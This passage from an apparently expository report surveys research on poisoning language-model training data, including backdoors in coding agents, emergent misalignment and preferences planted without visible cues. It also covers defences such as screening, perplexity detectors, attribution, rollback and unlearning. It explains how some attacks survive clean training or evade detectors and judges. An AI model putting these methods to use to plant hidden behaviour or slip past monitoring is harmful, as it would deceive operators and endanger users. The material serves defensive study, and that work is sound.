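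An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments posted on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to select good data:

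0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Automated posting makes that feasible, but the estimate assumes the attacker can post wherever there are comments.

The number 250 does not apply to every behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a backdoor that makes a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script. The researchers trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained each model on clean data to make it an agent. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to put where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user might supply without knowing it was a trigger. The table shows how often the finished agent issued the command in at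 least one of 32 attempts.

| Model size | File path | Rare string |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A share of 0.1% here is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish attack, the largest model issued the command for only 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. The exact rate is unreliable because it comes from one training run, and a run with more poisoned documents gave 0.8%. Still, an attack seems to need far more than 250 documents if the action it teaches must persist after the model is made into an agent.

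The form of the documents mattered even more. Some stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change, while others showed sample conversations in which an assistant followed it. With the file path trigger, the prose produced the 92.7% in the table and the conversations only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations later overwrite a way of responding but do not correct a false belief about what a situation requires. In Antonelli and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, examples of compliance were much more effective than bare requests, but the model answered right after a few training steps. Over a longer period, a rule that many varied documents state as fact may be more effective than examples.

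### Survival under further training

A company that trains on user data normally keeps training the model afterwards, so planted behaviour has to survive that later training. The standard example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to put security flaws into code when a trigger was present. The behaviour remained after safety training.

Later experiments disagree about how general this is. A simple approximation helps explain why. Let L_b be the loss on the backdoor, which is low when the backdoor works well. After one step of clean training with step size η:

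L_b(new) ≈ L_b(old) − η⟨g_b, g_c⟩

Here g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, and the angle brackets again denote an inner product. If the product is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor. If it is close to zero, the backdoor can survive a lot of clean training.

Zhan and colleagues used this reasoning to make a backdoor more durable. Their attacker supplies a whole model, which a developer then trains to be a coding agent. This risk is realistic because developers do build on other companies' models, as Cursor did when it started Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The backdoor makes the agent upload a file of passwords when it reads a certain code comment, and it worked every time before the developer's training. The refined version adds training that strengthens the backdoor and aligns its gradient with that of clean training.

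| Model size | Basic, after fine-tuning | Basic, after reinforcement learning | Refined, after fine-tuning | Refined, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning on clean examples removed most of the basic backdoor. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for solving programming tasks, barely reduced what remained. Someone who can only plant text in other people's sessions could not refine the weights this way, so the results for the basic backdoor are more relevant to that case.

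Clean training can also switch a backdoor off completely. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests was enough to create a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time. Clean DPO training then deactivated it. When Hu and colleagues applied DPO with preferences from the same public collection, the backdoor's success rate in their 4-billion-parameter agent fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. The results may differ because training a model to refuse harmful requests directly opposes a backdoor that makes it comply, but has little to do with one that makes it run a script when a file path appears.

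The effect of model size is also unsettled. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, with no trigger, and measured how much remained after clean fine-tuning. About 40% of the effect survived in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% survived in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. In the script attack, however, larger models were more vulnerable. Besides the trigger, the studies differ in how varied the planted text was. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short question-and-answer pairs, while the script attack used hundreds of thousands of different documents. All these models are small by current standards.

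Continued pretraining on clean text weakened Souly and colleagues' German backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training stages that turn a model into an assistant.

### Broader changes and the role of clean data

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. The nineteenth-century bird names from the previous section are a harmless example. Betley and colleagues described a harmful one in 2025. Models trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

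Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding ordinary data can strengthen such effects rather than dilute them. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with an outdated bird name. When they used the name Michael in unrelated questions, the model took on a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its answers. They then added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while the rate for other names stayed low.

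Their explanation is that the model needs a contrast. In the first dataset, every example is about birds and mentions Michael, so nothing indicates which of the two goes with the old-fashioned answers. Suppose a model predicts the persona's strength as 3a + b, where a is the weight on the bird task, b is the weight on the name, and the 3 reflects that the task is the more prominent feature. The poisoned examples require 3a + b = 1. Training that penalizes large weights gives a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so the name contributes only 0.1. Adding the clean examples, which have the task but neither Michael nor the persona, also requires 3a = 0. Then b must be 1, and the name alone produces the persona.

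The same thing happened with misalignment. Clarke and colleagues used training examples in which an assistant cheats on how a task is scored, each with an instruction to do whatever passes the scoring. Developers sometimes add such an instruction so the model associates cheating with it and behaves well without it. After training only on these examples, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time when the instruction was present. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%. Without the instruction, the rate stayed close to that of the untrained model.

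Clean data worked best when it closely resembled the poisoned data but lacked the trigger, and unrelated data weakened the backdoor. The number of poisoned examples also mattered. With 100 outdated bird names instead of 600, a second model showed the persona only 7.7% of the time. But a company's logs would naturally contain similar data without the trigger. If a few hundred sessions for one customer included the outside address and thousands of other invoice sessions did not, the model could learn to add the address only for that customer.

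In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for Michael. Nothing in the lists revealed the instruction, and training a fresh copy of the model on them had no visible effect. When they added 100,000 lists that the same model had produced without the instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when ordinary questions mentioned Michael. This kind of transfer requires the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it to have the same starting weights, as they do when a company trains a model on that model's own sessions. A planted record that changed how an agent worked might therefore leave traces even in sessions where it had no visible effect, although no experiment described here has tested this with a real agent's memory.

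## Screening, tracing and undoing updates to weights

When an attacker's text has changed a model's weights, the user has no record to find and delete. A defender can try to keep such text out of training, look for signs of a bad update, trace the update to its source, or remove its effect. Tracing and removal are much easier with a log of every update, but the operator must start the log before anything goes wrong.

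### Screening before an update

A service that trains on its users' messages can check each message before training on it. Feng, Qu and colleagues tried this against their own attack, in which increasingly harmful messages train a session adapter to comply with a final harmful request. They used Qwen3Guard, a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, and ended the session at the first message it labeled unsafe. This stopped all 100 attacks before the final request.

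The guard took between six and seven messages on average to flag one, so the adapter had usually trained on several of the attacker's messages by then. This does little harm if the service deletes the adapter when the session ends. A system that keeps its updates would also have to undo the ones made before the flag. Feng, Qu and colleagues don't report how often the guard flags ordinary conversations.

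This attack is easy to screen because the harmful wording that makes the updates effective also triggers the guard. But someone can teach a model to recommend a certain product, or to copy invoices to an outside address, with text that contains nothing for a safety guard to flag.

Training data can plant a preference without mentioning it, just as number lists made a model answer in German. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to general requests. They deleted every answer that referred to the target or that a judge model rated as even slightly favourable to it. The remaining answers looked ordinary, such as a description of an API as "A software intermediary." They trained other models on these answers and then asked each one 50 questions about its favourite person,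 country or religion.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on data processed by different defences. The baseline is removing a random tenth of the data. The judge in the next column had a full description of the attack and its target.

| Target | Random tenth removed | Informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
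| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target. The judge and a filter based on word frequencies each flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the same share as such filters flag in clean data. The informed judge had, however, caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. Even a classifier trained on samples of the poisoned answers stopped only the Stalin version of the attack on GPT-4.1 Mini.

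The attacker in this study wrote every answer in the training set, which a stranger who sends an email cannot do. The effect also depended on the share of answers that were poisoned, whereas the number of documents Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor barely changed with the size of the training set. A few poisoned sessions in a large company's logs would therefore probably have little effect of this kind. The risk could be greater for an adapter trained on one agent's output, because a planted text record might influence a large share of that output.

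### Detecting a bad update

An operator can also compare the model before and after an update. Antonelli and colleagues built a detector that does this using perplexity, which is the number e raised to the average loss per token. A loss of 3.0 gives a perplexity of about 20, the same uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

The provider keeps a secret list of 100 harmful requests, each with the opening of an answer that complies. For request q_i and answer t_i, the detector calculates how far the update lowered the answer's perplexity:

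D_i = PPL_before(t_i | q_i) − PPL_after(t_i | q_i)

It then divides the average of these 100 differences by their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary:

d = mean(D) / sd(D)

A high d means that compliant answers have become more likely across the whole list. The detector raises an alarm when d exceeds a threshold, which Antonelli and colleagues set for each model at between 0.56 and 0.91. They tested it on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, after five steps of training on examples of compliance. It caught every attack in the half of the data not used to set the thresholds, and it wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless training requests. The detector needs only the weights, not the training text. Antonelli and colleagues think an attacker who knew or guessed the secret list could probably evade it.

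Feng, Qu and colleagues applied the same detector to Qwen3-8B, comparing the adapter at the start of each session with the adapter just before the final request. With Antonelli and colleagues' threshold of 0.77, the detector flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, 73 of which had succeeded. Recalibrating the threshold on half of their sessions lowered it to 0.736, but the detector still caught none of the attacks in the other half.

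They say the detector failed because the attack's effect was narrow. The attack mainly makes the model more willing to answer the one request that the session was about, while the detector looks for a consistent change across all 100 requests. For example, suppose an update lowers the perplexity of half the answers by 4 and the other half by 6. The mean is 5, the standard deviation is about 1, and d is about 5. If an update instead lowers five answers by 40 each and leaves the other 95 unchanged, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is about 8.8, and d is only 0.23, although the model has changed a great deal on those five requests.

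Scoring each of the eleven updates separately and taking the highest score didn't help. With the original threshold, it flagged 80% of attack sessions and 81% of ordinary ones, partly because every session had eleven chances to exceed the threshold. When the threshold was recalibrated to allow up to 5% false alarms, it caught 6 of 50 attack sessions and wrongly flagged 5 of 200 ordinary ones.

A planted rule about invoices would be even harder to detect this way, because a list of harmful answers contains nothing about invoices. The operator could add tests of routine tasks but would have to guess which tasks an attacker had targeted.

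Questioning the finished model has a similar limit. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models about their preferences, a judge flagged a problem in every evaluation of the pro-Reagan attack, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned model. Direct questions were much less effective on a backdoored version that favoured Catholicism only when the request mentioned Reagan. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished either kind of poisoned model from the clean one.

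### Attribution and update logs

Suppose the operator notices that an agent is copying invoices to a stranger and wants to know which text taught it to do so. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. A common method, the influence function, can be written as:

influence of example i on answer y ≈ ⟨g_y, H⁻¹g_i⟩

H is a matrix that describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. For a large model it is far too big to write out, so researchers approximate it. Without H, the expression would be the inner product used earlier to estimate the effect of an update, with g_i as the gradient for the training example.

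*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) still describes finding which training data most influenced an output as an open problem. Its method starts from the output, briefly trains the model towards it and away from it, and measures which training texts become easier or harder for the model to predict. The method did better than earlier ones on measures of influence.

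A high influence score does not guarantee that removing the training example would change the behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the data. Different kinds of attribution can also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. This would be a problem in a dispute over whose data had corrupted a shared model.

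Researchers can properly check attribution only when they know which training examples caused a behavior. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) therefore mixes a few harmful, backdoored or false examples into a large set of harmless ones and tests whether attribution ranks the planted ones highest. In real training data, the responsible examples aren't labeled. Attribution also may not have a well-defined answer when thousands of examples each contribute a little to an effect, as in the Phantom Transfer data.

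If the system logs which text went into each update and where it came from, the operator can look up every update that used a particular email. The log doesn't establish that the email caused the behaviour, and it is little help if nobody suspects the email. Logging and attribution work best together. Attribution can suggest a few suspect texts from the log, and the operator can then retrain without them to see whether the behaviour disappears.

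### Rollback and replay

The simplest way to undo an update is to discard the adapter that contains it, as long as the operator has not merged the adapter into the main weights or trained on its output elsewhere. Little is lost with a session adapter, but discarding a personal adapter erases everything the system has learned about the user.

If the operator has saved copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, it can return to the last one from before the bad update. It can then replay the later training without the bad data. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system for such replays. The system logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the size of each step. During the replay, it keeps the removed example's place in the sequence but gives the example zero weight, so that nothing else changes.

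On models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, replaying training produced weights that were bit-for-bit identical to those from a separate run without the removed data. The log was at most 0.2% of the size of a single checkpoint. These tests used one GPU at a time and a fixed software set-up. The method works only if the original training run saved the necessary log and checkpoints.

For example, a personal adapter might have received 1,000 updates, one per session, with the stranger's email about invoices included in update 400. The system saves a checkpoint every 100 updates, so the checkpoint saved after update 400 already contains the attacker's rule, and the last clean one was saved after update 300.

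| Method | Good updates lost | Updates to run again | What may remain |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Discard the adapter | 999 | 0 | Nothing in the weights |
| Return to the checkpoint after update 300 | 699 | 0 | Nothing from update 400 |
| Replay updates 301 to 1,000 without number 400 | 0 | 699 | The rule, if later training text repeats it |
| Unlearning from the current weights | None outright, but some may weaken | 0, plus some new training steps | Traces of the rule, which later training may revive |

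Subtracting the change that update 400 made would be quicker but only approximate, because every later update started from weights that the bad one had altered. In the two-answer model from earlier, suppose the bad text raises the score for "archive" from 0 to 0.2. A correct text then trains the model towards "nobody". Because the model is now slightly more wrong, this step is larger and lowers the score by 0.22, to −0.02. Subtracting the bad update leaves −0.22, whereas a replay without it would have given −0.20. The gap is small after one step but could grow over 600 steps.

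Replay can be almost as expensive as the original training. Suppose the attacker's text went into m of the updates, scattered at random. Even with a checkpoint just before the earliest of them, the share of training to repeat is on average about:

m / (m + 1)

This is half the training for one bad update and about 95% for 20. When Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the data from the largest model, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. That may be acceptable for a small personal adapter, but repeating most of the training of a company's shared model to remove a few hundred sessions would be a much harder decision.

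Replay can also reintroduce the planted rule. Suppose that in session 620 the agent followed the rule and copied an invoice to the outside address, and the system then trained on the agent's output. A replay that leaves out only update 400 would teach the model the rule again at update 620. To prevent this, the operator would need a record that session 620 depended on update 400, similar to the links between records in a text memory. Searching later sessions for the outside address would find session 620, but it would miss sessions in which the rule changed the agent's output less visibly. Returning to the checkpoint after update 300 avoids the problem because it also discards every session the rule could have affected.

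### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning starts from the current weights and tries to remove the effect of chosen data without repeating the training. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word should have a strict meaning. If F is the data to forget, the result should be close to a model retrained without F:

distance(unlearned model, model retrained without F) ≤ τ

The tolerance τ sets how close the match must be. Many methods presented as unlearning have a weaker goal, which is only to make the model less likely to give certain answers. An agent could pass a test of that goal by no longer stating the invoice rule when asked, yet still add the outside address when it sends an invoice.

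A typical method trains the model to predict the unwanted text worse while keeping its other answers the same. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, use steps of the form:

W_new = W_old + ηG⁻¹∇L_F

L_F is the loss on the data to forget, so moving in the direction of its gradient makes that data less likely. The matrix G describes how strongly weight changes would affect the model's answers on data the operator wants to keep, and G⁻¹ makes the step smaller in the directions that would affect those answers most. This calculation is closely related to the influence function. In one test, a single step made a model's answers about invented authors resemble those of a model that had never trained on data about them.

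McKinney and colleagues removed knowledge related to biological weapons from a 7-billion-parameter model, then trained it for 200 more steps. Nearly all of the knowledge came back when the new text was on a related subject. When the knowledge had been removed with either of two older methods, training on Wikipedia articles was enough to bring it back. Applying the saved unlearning step again removed part of the recovered knowledge, so an operator that keeps control of the weights could repeat the step after each round of training.

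*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that unlearning is easy to reverse with later training because it mostly alters the dominant components of a model's internal representations. Changes to minor components are harder to reverse, and a method that targets them resisted relearning better.

*Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests UMU, a method that can be added to existing ones. UMU simulates relearning on a copy of the model and trains the real model to keep the removed facts suppressed after relearning. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and facts about invented authors. The first three columns of figures show how much of the correct answers the model still gives, so lower is better. The last column shows its accuracy at sorting news articles, a new task, after training on that task.

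| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on a tenth of the removed facts | After ordinary training | New task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GD | 19.3 | 45.4 | 21.0 | 82.0% |
| GD with UMU | 18.5 | 25.0 | 19.1 | 85.2% |
| RMU | 14.0 | 88.0 | 20.3 | 79.7% |
| RMU with UMU | 13.7 | 52.3 | 15.4 | 84.0% |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.2 | 18.5 | 83.5% |
| NPO with UMU | 17.7 | 15.1 | 14.9 | 86.1% |

Of the three methods without UMU, RMU seemed to remove facts best, but retraining on a tenth of the removed facts restored most of the rest. NPO resisted this retraining well, but in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), it quickly lost its effect when researchers retrained the model on all the removed data.

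The last column of the table shows accuracy on the new task, because a model that has become bad at learning anything will also fail to relearn what it forgot. In one variant of UMU, Li and colleagues kept the model's answers close to those it gave before the rehearsed training. This variant resisted relearning about as well as full UMU, but its accuracy on the new task fell to 78.9%. That loss would be unacceptable in a system that remembers by changing its weights, since it has to keep learning.

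Some forgetting has proved more durable. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers removed five topics from a model, then retrained it on two of them for 1,000 steps. The model then answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. An older method designed to resist relearning did much worse in their tests.

Most unlearning research removes facts rather than planted behaviour. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) cites research in which leading unlearning methods failed to remove the effects of poisoned data, and proposes a method for backdoors. *DUP* (2025) reports better results by first detecting the poisoned examples and then unlearning them through an adapter. Its success depends on finding those examples, which is hard when the planted text looks ordinary.

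For the agent with the invoice rule, ordinary work could be the main threat to unlearning. Li and colleagues cite a study in which a model that had stopped giving certain names gave them again after training on similarly phrased questions about other invented authors. An agent that keeps learning from its sessions will see many more invoices, most of them similar to the one it learned the rule from.
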